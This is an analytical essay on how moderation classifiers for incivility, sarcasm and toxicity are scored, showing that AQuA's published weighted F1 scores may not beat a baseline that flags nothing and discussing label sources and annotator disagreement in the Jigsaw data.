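The score of such a program depends only on how common grade 0 is. Let *p* be the share of test comments with grade 0. A program that answers 0 every time is right on a share *p* of its answers, so its precision for grade 0 is *p*. It misses no comment with grade 0, so its recall is 1, and its F1 for that grade is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 for grades 1, 2 and 3 is 0, because it never gives them. Weighted F1 multiplies each grade's F1 by the grade's share of the comments, so only grade 0 contributes:

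weighted F1 = *p* × 2*p*/(1 + *p*) = 2*p*²/(1 + *p*)

Macro F1 would divide the F1 for grade 0 by four, the number of grades.

| Share of comments with grade 0 | Weighted F1 of always answering 0 | Macro F1 of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.24 |

AQuA's scores cannot be compared with this baseline without knowing how many of the 2,614 test comments have grade 0 in each category. Behrendt and colleagues do not give these counts, and neither does Behrendt's doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Processing for Discussion Platforms* (2026), which reprints the same scores.

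But the formula can also be solved for the share of grade-0 comments at which a program that flags nothing would match each adapter's score. If the real share is higher, the adapter did worse than that program. The last column of the table shows the grade-0 share among the crowd-rated comments, for which the team did publish counts.

| Category | AQuA's score | Grade-0 share at which flagging nothing scores the same | Grade-0 share among crowd-rated comments |
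|---|---|---|---|
| Screaming | 0.81 | 87% | 93% |
| Vulgarity | 0.74 | 82% | 95% |
| Insults | 0.87 | 91% | 96% |
| Sarcasm | 0.48 | 62% | 76% |
| Discrimination | 0.88 | 92% | 96% |

If the test comments had the same mix as the crowd-rated ones, a classifier that flagged nothing would score higher than all five adapters. The team says the crowd-rated comments reflect the imbalance in the data as a whole, but the crowd-rated comments are probably more civil than the test comments. Some of them come from a second source, an online consultation about the future of German public television. Most probably do, because the training comments must all have a discrimination grade, and about 1,560 of the crowd-rated comments have none. Nearly half of the crowd-rated comments also propose a solution, which fits a consultation better than a news outlet's Facebook page.

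The vulgarity adapter would beat the baseline, a program that flags nothing, only if more than 18 percent of the test comments contained some vulgarity. In the GermEval data, which also come from Facebook, the figure was 3 to 6 percent. Even allowing for the deleted comments in the AQuA data and for coders who gave a 1 in doubtful cases, 18 percent seems too high, so the vulgarity adapter very probably scored below the baseline. The sarcasm adapter probably did too, since more than 38 percent of the comments would have to contain some sarcasm for it to score higher. For insults and discrimination, the comparison is too close to tell whether the adapters beat the baseline.

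### The English test and the number 70.40

The team also tested the adapters on English comments, and for this test they published the label counts. The comments come from the SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus, compiled at Simon Fraser University in Canada. According to the Discourse Processing Lab's *SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* (2018), it contains 10,339 opinion articles published in *The Globe and Mail* between 2012 and 2016, and about 1.28 million comments on them. Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* that 1,043 of the comments have toxicity labels. The labels have four levels. For a predecessor, the *Constructiveness Toxicity Corpus*, crowdworkers answered the question "How toxic is the comment?" with "not toxic", "mildly toxic", "toxic" or "very toxic".

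Behrendt and colleagues machine-translated the comments into German because the adapters were trained on German comments about German politics. They treated each adapter's grade, from 0 to 3, as a prediction of the comment's toxicity level on the same scale. Of the comments, 829 were at level 0 (not toxic), 172 at level 1, 35 at level 2 and 7 at level 3. These counts add up to 1,043, the number Kolhatkar and colleagues report, although the text of the AQuA paper gives 1,121.

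Of the 1,043 comments, 829 are at level 0, so their share, *p*, is 0.7948. A program that always answers "not toxic" therefore has a weighted F1 of 2*p*²/(1 + *p*), or 0.7040. That is 70.40 on the paper's scale, where 100 is a perfect score, and it equals the insult adapter's published score.

| Adapter | Weighted F1 against toxicity |
|---|---|
| *Always answering "not toxic"* | *70.40* |
| Insults | 70.40 |
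| Comments on other users' personal characteristics | 70.40 |
| Comments on the tone or spelling of other comments | 70.40 |
| Greetings and farewells | 69.89 |
| Respect or thanks | 69.67 |
| Screaming | 67.96 |
| Sarcasm | 66.12 |
| Discrimination | 65.84 |
| Vulgarity | 65.64 |
| Personal stories | 65.33 |
| Relevance to the topic | 13.22 |

None of the 20 adapters scored above 70.40. The team describes the scores of the toxicity-related adapters as good, but the adapter for greetings and farewells scored higher as a predictor of toxicity than those for screaming, sarcasm, discrimination and vulgarity. This is presumably because greetings are rare in comments on newspaper columns. An adapter that almost always predicts 0 scores close to 70.40 whatever it is supposed to detect, while one that often predicts other values, such as the relevance adapter, scores very low.

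The match suggests that the insult adapter assigned 0 to all 1,043 comments, since flagging even one would have changed the published score. Flagging one non-toxic comment would have given 70.35. Flagging one toxic comment would have given 70.43 with the wrong level and about 70.6 with the right one.

A score of 70.40 does not prove that the adapter flagged nothing, because the effects of several flags could cancel out. The score would also round to 70.40 if the adapter had flagged three non-toxic comments and four toxic ones, giving those four the wrong level. But two other adapters have exactly the same score, and both are for categories that hardly ever occur. Only one of the 178 crowd-rated comments had a grade above 0 in either category. It is much more likely that all three adapters stayed at 0 than that three sets of errors happened to cancel out.

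This doesn't show that the insult adapter never flags anything in German. Translation may have removed the wording that would have triggered it. The training procedure also makes an adapter that flags nothing less likely, because the team kept the version of each adapter with the best macro F1, and a version that detected even a few insults would usually have beaten one that detected none. But the German weighted F1 of 0.87 is not evidence against such an adapter, because flagging nothing would also score 0.87 if about 91 percent of the German test comments contained no insult.

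### Below the baseline but not necessarily useless

The other four incivility adapters did flag comments, since they scored below 70.40. Each false alarm can lower the score by only a limited amount, so the published scores imply a minimum number of false alarms. The vulgarity adapter must have flagged at least 96 of the 829 non-toxic comments, the discrimination adapter at least 92, the sarcasm adapter at least 87 and the screaming adapter about 50. The scores do not show how many toxic comments these adapters found.

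The test does not show that these adapters are worthless, because it measured them against toxicity, which none of them was built to detect. A comment can be vulgar without being toxic, so if the vulgarity adapter correctly flagged "this budget is crap", it may have lost points. The test also compared levels, so an adapter that gave a mildly toxic comment a 3 was marked wrong even though it had detected the toxicity. A program that flagged all 214 toxic comments with no false alarms, but gave each a 3, would have scored only 79.5, about nine points more than one that flagged nothing.

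Even on its own task, a useful detector can have a lower weighted F1 than a baseline that flags nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments with 100 insults, suppose a detector flags 250 comments, 80 of them correctly. A moderator who reads only those 250 comments sees 80 percent of the insults and skips three quarters of the discussion. The detector's weighted F1 is 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the baseline. Its macro F1 is much higher than the baseline's, at 0.67 compared with 0.47.

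Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to transcripts from Europolis, an event at which citizens from several European countries discussed migration and climate change, and printed the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring contributions with the adapters' grades. Two of these grades look like false alarms. The discrimination adapter gave a 3 to a speaker's argument that people who face religious persecution should receive asylum and that Germany, with its ageing population, needs immigrants. The sarcasm adapter gave a 1 to a contribution in which someone thanked the group and asked a participant called Aurore whether she still wanted to speak. The first may have happened because comments about migrants and religion were often discriminatory in the training data, so the adapter partly learned to react to the topic. Six contributions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are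 consistent with the large number of false alarms in the English test.

### Why weighted F1 rewards silence

Behrendt and colleagues report weighted F1 because the data are highly imbalanced and some categories rarely occur. Researchers often give this reason, but Opitz found them giving it for macro F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which respond to imbalance in the opposite way. Macro F1 gives a rare grade as much influence as a common one, whereas weighted F1 gives it almost none. In the English test, the seven very toxic comments determine 0.7 percent of the weighted score and a quarter of the macro score.

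Opitz checks common metrics for five properties. Weighted F1 has only one of them, and macro F1 has four.

- *Class sensitivity* means that the metric does not treat correct predictions (or errors) in every class alike. Weighted F1 has this property.
- *Monotonicity* means that an additional error never raises the score. Weighted F1 lacks it. Suppose a program flags nothing in 100 comments, half of them uncivil, and so scores 0.333. If the test set gains one more civil comment and the program wrongly flags it, the score rises to 0.334, because civil comments now have a slightly larger weight.
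- *Class decomposability* means that the score is a plain average over the classes. Weighted F1 lacks it, because its average depends on the size of the classes.
- *Prevalence invariance* means that the score stays the same when a class becomes more or less common but the classifier treats each class as before. Neither weighted nor macro F1 has it.
- *Chance correction* means that programs that guess without looking at the comments cannot exceed a known limit. For macro F1 with four classes, the limit is 0.25. For weighted F1 there is none, and the baseline can come arbitrarily close to 1.

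For AQuA, the missing chance correction matters more than the failure of monotonicity, which has only a tiny effect in examples like this one.

Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. In a 2017 competition, 37 teams classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and Opitz recomputed the scores of the best eight under several metrics. Accuracy and weighted F1 ranked the eight in the same order, except that two neighbouring systems swapped places. The top system under both had finished fifth on the official metric, average recall over the three classes.

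Weighted F1 has some merit when some classes are tiny, because macro F1 is not very reliable if one comment can change it a lot. If a program found one of the seven very toxic comments in the English test, with no false alarms at that level, its F1 for that level would go from 0 to 0.25, and its macro F1 would rise by about 0.06. But a simpler remedy would be to merge grades 1 to 3 into a single class, "present", and report its F1. Moderators and researchers mostly want to know whether a comment contains an insult, and the exact grade matters less.

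### What scores for each class would have shown

Very different detectors can have the same weighted F1. The three detectors in the table each classify 1,000 comments as insulting or not, and all have a weighted F1 of 0.87, which is the score of AQuA's insult adapter.

| Insults among 1,000 comments | Comments flagged | Flagged correctly | Weighted F1 | Insult F1 | Recall for insults | Macro F1 |
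|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 190 | 130 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

One program finds none of the insults, another finds a third, and the last finds two thirds. The weighted F1 alone doesn't show which of them AQuA's insult adapter resembles. The F1 or recall for insults would show this, as would the number of insults in the test set together with the number of comments the adapter flagged. The team had to calculate macro F1 during training to choose the best version of each adapter, so they could at least have reported it for the test set with little extra work.

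Opitz recommends publishing recall for each class when there are only a few classes, because readers can apply it to other data. A researcher who runs a detector on a new discussion knows what share of comments it flags. If the researcher also has an estimate of how common insults are there, the precision follows:

precision ≈ recall × share of insults / share of comments flagged

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.5 and flags 8 percent of the comments in a discussion where about 4 percent are insults. Its precision is roughly 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.08, or 0.25, so about three in four flags are false alarms. This estimate can't be made from weighted F1 alone, and it holds only if recall is the same on the new data, which Opitz acknowledges is an idealisation.

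Behrendt and colleagues have published the code and the trained adapters, so researchers who want to use the insult adapter can fill the gap themselves. In an afternoon, they could label a sample of their own comments, run the adapter on it and count how many of the insults, if any, it flags.

### AQuA in use

AQuA has been public since 2024, and two later works use it. Neither retests the five detectors against human labels, but both show how people use the scores.

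The first is Behrendt's thesis, which includes a field experiment from July 2024 on a citizen participation platform. For ten days, 1,356 people from Germany discussed euthanasia or restrictions on alcohol sales in small groups. The platform highlighted the three comments with the highest AQuA scores as "top comments" in some groups and three random comments in others, while a control group saw no highlights.

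| Measure | AQuA's top comments | Random top comments | No top comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per person | 9.40 | 9.58 | 9.16 |
| Perceived civility (1–7) | 6.84 | 6.83 | 6.77 |
| Perceived rationality (1–7) | 5.67 | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion (1–7) | 5.71 | 5.63 | 5.63 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Behrendt reports that unplanned, more targeted comparisons found some advantages for AQuA's choices over random ones, and that, in a preliminary analysis, highlighting improved the euthanasia discussions regardless of who or what chose the comments. The experiment provides little evidence that AQuA's choices are better than random ones, and even less about the incivility adapters, because their grades barely affect the AQuA score and participants already rated the control discussions 6.77 out of 7 for civility, which left almost no room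 for improvement.

The thesis describes the adapters' performance as reliable across several dimensions. One of its tables labels the base model as uncased, but the scores in the table are for the cased model, which the code in the appendix also loads. Users who rely on the table could pair the adapters with the wrong model.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) used AQuA to compare discussions among language models with discussions among people. In 1,980 runs, groups of five models debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models' average AQuA score was 2.939, compared with 2.980 for the human discussions. Flechtner concludes that the models match people in the form of their discussions but integrate different views much less, and warns that AQuA measures how participants talk, not whether they reason together.

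Flechtner also takes the adapters' grades as a sign that vulgarity and sarcasm were negligible. This is easy to believe for vulgarity, since commercial language models rarely swear unless asked, but the grades add little evidence for it. A detector that misses most cases gives low grades to any discussion, and the published scores do not rule out that the vulgarity and sarcasm adapters miss most cases.

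## Sarcasm detection: labels, context and scores

AQuA's sarcasm detector scored 0.48, by far the lowest of its five incivility detectors. Sarcasm is harder to detect than the other four kinds of incivility because sarcastic comments can use polite words, and harder to score because people often disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic. The score also depends on whether the test labels come from readers, the comments' writers or hashtags.

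### Polite words, hostile meaning

A program can detect shouting by counting capital letters and catch much of the vulgarity with a list of swear words, but no such list works for sarcasm. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives an example from a debate about evolution, in which someone answers "Your attitude is wrong" with "Now there is some persuasive debating". The answer is a compliment on its own, and only the post before it shows that the writer means the opposite.

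Sometimes the missing information is about the person posting. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) quotes a tweet thanking an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. The person who posted it explained that the author had berated them there, which an outsider could not have known from the tweet.

To recognize sarcasm, readers also need to share the writer's view of what is obviously false. Crowdworkers rated "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" as sarcastic with 72 percent confidence. Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, point out that this reading rests on an assumption and that none of the crowdworkers were from Iran or Turkey.

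*Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021) used a word-list tool to rate the wording of the same collection of news comments from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Hostile comments averaged −0.18 and healthy ones +0.04. Sarcastic comments averaged +0.10, the highest of any group, so a detector that relies on negative words will miss many of them.

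### Where the labels come from

Price and colleagues' Unhealthy Comments Corpus contains 44,355 comments of up to 250 characters from *The Globe and Mail*, drawn from the larger collection that also supplied AQuA's English test. Three to five crowdworkers judged each comment, typically in 12 or 13 seconds, without seeing the article or the other comments. The questionnaire defined sarcasm as irony that mocks or conveys contempt, or any remark whose intended meaning differs from its literal one.

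The crowdworkers labelled 4.3 percent of the comments sarcastic. Their alpha was 0.34, about half the usual minimum and far below that of GermEval's trained annotators, who knew something of the thread. Readers who see a comment alone miss sarcasm that depends on the discussion. They also label comments sarcastic when they aren't, and a common mistake in early trials was to label every joke sarcastic.

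In a survey, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to supply one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explain why the first was sarcastic, and rewrite it without sarcasm. A linguist discarded examples with unclear explanations, which left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 other tweets. This method captures what the writer meant, but it misses mockery that readers see and the writer did not intend or would not admit. Only 324 of the 777 sarcastic tweets contradict the facts and criticise an addressee. Many of the others are mild irony, such as a joke that staring into the fridge without choosing anything is a good diet.

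Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, used writers' labels for a competition called iSarcasmEval. The English training data were again old tweets, but the recruitment platform restricted the collection of participants' tweets, so people wrote new texts on request for the test. The organisers suspect that such texts contain clearer signs of sarcasm, and suggest this as a reason for the slightly higher scores in the Arabic part of the competition. If they are right, the English test may also be easier than a test on ordinary tweets.

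Hashtags are the easiest source of sarcasm labels. A researcher collects tweets tagged #sarcasm, removes the tag and labels the remaining text sarcastic. Some of these labels are wrong because people also use the tag to talk about sarcasm. Untagged sarcasm ends up among the non-sarcastic examples, and none of the tweets in iSarcasm had such a tag. Tagged tweets may also differ from other sarcastic tweets, since people have most reason to add a tag when readers might otherwise miss the sarcasm.

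The three labelling methods often disagree about the same text. Oprea and Magdy had three outsiders judge each of 459 test tweets and took the majority verdict. The outsiders recognised 61 of the 87 tweets that their writers called sarcastic, but also labelled 50 others sarcastic, which gives an F1 of 0.62 for the sarcastic class. F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as the truth, so a program that reproduced the writers' labels perfectly would also score 0.62 against these readers. Hashtags agree with readers no better than writers do. In an older collection by Riloff and colleagues, annotators who saw tweets without their hashtags called 58 percent of the tagged ones not sarcastic.

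### Scores on each kind of label

Price and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT with a single crowdworker on the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, using the other crowdworkers' combined verdict as the truth. BERT had a ROC AUC of 0.84 for hostility and 0.64 for sarcasm, while the crowdworker had 0.76 and 0.72. Sarcasm was the only one of the seven labels on which BERT did worse than the crowdworker, even though BERT has an advantage on this metric because its graded scores can rank comments, while a person answers only yes or no.

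A detector with an AUC of 0.64 has little practical use when sarcasm is this rare. If the scores of sarcastic and other comments follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that finds half of the sarcastic comments also flags about 31 percent of the rest. When 4.3 percent of comments are sarcastic, only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct.

Gilda and colleagues trained a different network on the same data and reported a micro F1 of 88.8 percent. Micro F1 pools the hits and errors for all eight labels before computing the score. By their own label counts, a program that labels every comment healthy and nothing else would have a micro F1 of 86.4 percent. Their network's AUC for sarcasm was 0.57. They removed capitalization and punctuation from the text, which may have made sarcasm harder to detect in comments like "the BEST places to be a woman!"

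The scores on writers' labels and hashtags are F1 scores, which depend on how common sarcasm is in the test data. The last column of the table shows the F1 score a program would get by calling everything sarcastic, assuming all the scores are for the sarcastic class.

| Labels from | Data | Share sarcastic | Best model | Calling everything sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | tweets collected by Ptáček and colleagues | 56% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
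| Outside readers | tweets collected by Riloff and colleagues, many with hashtags | 20% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Writers | iSarcasm | 19% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Writers | iSarcasmEval, English | 14% | 0.61 | 0.25 |

Oprea and Magdy tested the same kinds of model in the first three rows and stress the fall in F1 from 0.87 to 0.36. A good part of that fall comes from the smaller share of sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm. On iSarcasm, their best model found 69 of the 87 sarcastic tweets but also flagged about 223 of the 372 others. If it missed and wrongly flagged tweets at the same rates on data that are 56 percent sarcastic, its F1 would be about 0.70.

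The share of sarcastic tweets is nearly equal in the two collections, so it cannot explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.36. The tweets in the older collection were probably easier to classify. Of those that the annotators had labelled sarcastic, Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 371, and 345 of these had originally carried a hashtag. The iSarcasm tweets, by contrast, are ordinary posts.

At iSarcasmEval, 43 teams entered the English task, and 15 scored below 0.25, the score a system would get by labeling every text sarcastic. A plain BERT model scored 0.35. The winning team combined three larger models and added other sarcasm datasets to the training data.

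*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) compares writers' and readers' sarcasm labels on the same texts. In the study, 188 people wrote 7,040 replies to everyday situations, such as a friend giving a watering can to someone who owns no plants. The writers then rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and other people rated the same replies. BERT-type models scored 0.65 to 0.67 when trained and tested on the writers' labels, and 0.69 to 0.70 on the readers' labels. The readers' labels were easier to predict, but only by 0.03 to 0.04.

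Changing the texts affects scores far more. Models trained on sarcastic posts from debate forums scored 0.77 to 0.80 on other posts from those forums, but 0.45 to 0.54 on the iSarcasmEval texts. Sarcasm in debate forums is often angry and full of swear words, while sarcasm on Twitter is often self-mocking.

### What context adds

Adding context has so far produced only small measured gains in sarcasm detection, even though people need context to recognise sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli trained the same models with and without a description of the situation, and the description raised the scores by 0.01 to 0.03. On dialogue from television comedies it made no real difference. They warn that this may be due to their short training and their method, which simply joined the description to the reply.

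Information about the writer can have a much larger effect, though not necessarily for a good reason. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, predicted whether a tweet was sarcastic from the writer's earlier tweets alone. On the hashtag data, this gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for a model that read only the tweet. A classifier can therefore score well on hashtag data by recognising the kind of person who uses the hashtag, so a high score is weak evidence that it can recognise sarcasm.

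Classifiers that used only a writer's earlier tweets reached an F1 of at most 0.55 on 701 tweets labelled by outside readers, and 0.83 on the same tweets relabelled by hashtag. Oprea and Magdy conclude that a writer's history predicts intended sarcasm but not perceived sarcasm. The two scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because relabelling also raised the share of sarcastic tweets from 27 to 58 percent. That raised the F1 for calling every tweet sarcastic from 0.43 to 0.73, so both results are about 0.1 above that baseline. The test set also had only 62 tweets.

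### Large language models

Large language models encode far more world knowledge than the networks of 2019, which should help them detect sarcasm that relies on a remark being obviously false. *RAM-SD* describes them as the best sarcasm detectors available, but sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that size alone does not ensure that a model understands sarcasm, particularly sarcasm that depends on culture or context.

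 The remedy that *RAM-SD* (2026) proposes is to divide the work among several specialised model agents instead of relying on a single prompt.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compares detectors trained on human labels with detectors trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same television dialogue. A text classifier had an F1 of 69.1 percent when trained on the human labels and 60.2 percent when trained on GPT-4o's. Adding the audio raised these scores only to 70.8 and 61.8 percent. A loss of nine points is considerable for a researcher who wants to replace human coders.

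Individual errors often involve missing background. *Commander-GPT* (2025) includes the post "the pa welcome center is hopping today", which is sarcastic because a welcome center is usually quiet. A model prompted to reason step by step took it literally. Other prompting methods treated hashtags as a sign of sarcasm.

Some apparent errors may be faults in the labels. *ChatGPT* (2023), an early evaluation of OpenAI's chatbot, includes the comment "Fuddle duddle is back!" from the Unhealthy Comments Corpus. The chatbot called it sarcastic, while the corpus label was "healthy". Canadians know the phrase as what former prime minister Pierre Trudeau said he had mouthed in Parliament, but many of the crowdworkers probably did not, and neither they nor the chatbot saw the discussion around the comment. Because agreement among the crowdworkers was low (an alpha of 0.34), it is hard to say whether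 the label or the chatbot's answer was wrong.

Prompts often leave out the context too. *Small Wins Big* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi 4 and Gemma 3 on sentences that mix Hindi and English. Each prompt contained one sentence and asked for one of two labels. This measures how well a model guesses from the wording alone. Measuring the value of context would require running the same model on the same comments with and without the thread. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better than GPT-4o and these four, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

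### Which labels a moderation tool needs

A developer of moderation software could reply that low scores on iSarcasm don't matter because the tool should detect perceived mockery. Readers who feel mocked may leave a discussion whatever the writer meant. Oprea and Magdy similarly suggest that intended sarcasm matters for opinion mining, where a researcher wants to know what the writer thinks, and perceived sarcasm matters for detecting hate speech.

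A tool that matched outside readers' judgments exactly would score only 0.62 on iSarcasm, which uses writers' own labels, so a low score there is weak evidence against the tool. But it matters whose perception the labels record. A crowdworker who sees one comment for a few seconds is a poor substitute for someone who has followed the thread. *Really?* (Lukin and Walker, 2017) used labels from a debate forum that come closer to that reader's view, because seven crowdworkers judged each post together with the post it answered. The paper's best sarcasm classifier, which learned typical phrases and sentence patterns, had a precision of 62 percent and a recall of 52 percent. The same method reached 75 and 62 percent for nasty posts.

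The writer's intention still matters when a moderator punishes someone. Outsiders perceived 111 of the test tweets as sarcastic, but the writers of 50 of those said they were sincere. Hiding such a comment may spare other readers, but a warning for mockery would often go to someone who meant no harm.

Sarcasm is also not always uncivil. Crowdworkers on the Unhealthy Comments Corpus mostly thought that sarcastic comments had a place in a healthy conversation. A moderation test therefore needs labels for biting mockery, the narrower sense of sarcasm used in the German codebooks. Several people who know the forum and can see the thread should assign these labels. The test should keep the forum's natural share of sarcasm and report how well a single reader agrees with the others, so that a model's score can be compared with a human's.

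Building such a test set takes a lot of labor. If 4.3 percent of comments are sarcastic, finding 100 sarcastic ones means labelling about 2,300. With five readers per comment and 12.5 seconds per judgment, that takes about 40 hours of work in total, and longer if the readers also read the thread.

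## The Jigsaw comment data: accuracy when annotators disagree

Many English toxicity classifiers were trained on comments that Jigsaw collected and had labelled, often by ten readers per comment. Jigsaw used these comments in three public competitions between 2018 and 2020, and the winning scores look close to perfect. But the readers often disagreed, and the labels record only the majority opinion. Classifiers do much worse when they are scored against each reader's own opinion.

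### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

The data go back to a study of English Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and leave each other messages. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, extracted 63 million comments from the pages' edit histories, which preserve attacks that someone later deleted. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9 percent were personal attacks. That is too few to train a classifier well, so the team added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time they were blocked, and 16.9 percent of those were attacks. Attacks make up 11.7 percent of the combined set, about 13 times their share on the talk pages.

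At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment. The team tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.45, compared with 0.73 to 0.89 for the five kinds of incivility at GermEval, where a few trained annotators labeled the comments.

The team's classifier, a simple model that looks at short strings of characters, had a ROC AUC of 0.97 at predicting the majority verdict of ten crowdworkers. When other crowdworkers predicted the same verdict, one person reached 0.89 and the pooled judgement of three reached 0.95. On random talk-page comments, however, the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.63, so its F1 was also 0.63. It wrongly flagged only 0.34 percent of harmless comments, but these outnumber attacks by about 110 to 1, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

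The added comments from blocked users inflate F1. With attacks at 11.7 percent of comments and the same recall and false-alarm rate, F1 would be 0.76. *WAC* (2020) reports macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.89 for other classifiers on the Wikipedia data, but those scores include harmless comments, which are easy to classify.

### Three competitions and Detoxify

Jigsaw also had crowdworkers rate Wikipedia comments for toxicity. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that 9.6 percent of 159,686 comments were toxic. Jigsaw used the rated comments for a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and two more competitions followed. The second competition used comments from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive.

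The sizes in the table come from TensorFlow and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, and the scores from Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*.

| Year | Task | Comments | Metric | Winning score | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Six kinds of toxicity, Wikipedia | 159,571 training, 63,978 test | ROC AUC, averaged over six labels | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| 2019 | Toxicity with less bias against groups, Civil Comments | 1,804,874 training, 97,320 test | Several ROC AUCs combined | 0.947 | 0.936 |
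| 2020 | Toxicity in six languages other than English | 8,000 validation, 63,812 test | ROC AUC | 0.954 | 0.917 (validation set) |

Detoxify is an open-source library from the company Unitary, with one classifier for each Jigsaw competition. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recorded about 75,000 downloads of the 2019 classifier in one month. Most of Detoxify's scores are within about 0.01 of those of the winning entries, which combined many models. Unitary warns that it tested the classifiers mostly on Jigsaw's test sets and that they may behave unexpectedly elsewhere.

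None of the competitions used F1. ROC AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks comments, so it does not show how many flags would be wrong at a given threshold. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 16 models trained on the 2019 data, where 8 percent of comments are toxic. The models' ROC AUC was between 0.95 and 0.98, but their macro F1, here evidently the average of the F1 scores for six kinds of toxicity, was between 0.33 and 0.47. The model with the best ROC AUC assigned 88 percent of the labels it should have, but 60 percent of the labels it assigned were wrong.

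The training data and the threshold probably explain much of this. Duchêne and colleagues discarded nine tenths of the harmless training comments, so half of the remaining ones were toxic in some way, and the models learned a much higher rate of toxicity than the test set has. They still used a threshold of 0.5. A higher one, chosen on a validation set with the natural share of toxic comments, would probably have given a better F1. An older type of network had a lower ROC AUC (0.966) but the best pooled F1 of the 16 models (0.60), so the best model depends on the metric.

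### From ten votes to one label

For the toxicity labels, annotators chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The 2019 data include the share of each comment's annotators who considered it toxic. Researchers usually turn that share into a yes-or-no label. Duchêne and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if the share was above 0.5.

If 6 of 10 annotators call a comment toxic, it gets the same "toxic" label as a comment that all 10 call toxic. A classifier is scored as correct if it flags the first comment and as wrong if it doesn't, even though 4 of the annotators did not call that comment toxic.

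The label also depends on which annotators were on the panel. If 60 percent of all potential annotators would call the comment toxic, a new panel of ten has a 63 percent chance of a majority for "toxic", a 20 percent chance of a tie and a 17 percent chance of a majority for "not toxic". A tie makes the comment toxic if the rule is "at least half" but not if it is "more than half".

### The disagreement deconvolution

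Some of the four dissenting annotators may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separate such slips from real differences of opinion so that they can compare a classifier with each person's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers.

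1. **Estimate how often people slip.** The 2019 data contain 100,696 cases in which the same annotator judged the same comment again. If *p* is the chance that an answer is a slip, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2. Gordon and colleagues sorted comments into 20 groups by their share of toxic votes and calculated *p* for each group. In the group that contains the 6-of-10 comment, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so *p* is 0.176.
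2. **Remove the slips.** If *s* is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the expected share of toxic votes is *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*. Setting this to 0.6 gives *s* = (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 0.65. Of 100 votes on such comments, about 54 are stable toxic verdicts, 28 are stable non-toxic verdicts and 18 are slips. Opinion is slightly less divided than the votes suggest, because slips pull the result towards an even split.
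3. **Draw new test labels.** The method draws ten labels for each comment at random from the estimated split, leaving out the slips.
4. **Compute the usual metrics.** The classifier still gives one verdict per comment, but the comparison is with each of the ten labels. If it flags the 6-of-10 comment, it gets about 6.5 hits and 3.5 false alarms.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a perfect program, which always predicts the majority's verdict, and to a real classifier, a neural network based on a popular design from the 2019 competition. The F1 scores in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

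| Program | Test labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Majority verdict | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect | Every vote as cast | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Perfect | Primary labels, slips estimated from repeated answers | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | Primary labels, slips estimated from voting patterns | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Real classifier | Majority verdict | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
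| Real classifier | Primary labels, slips estimated from repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

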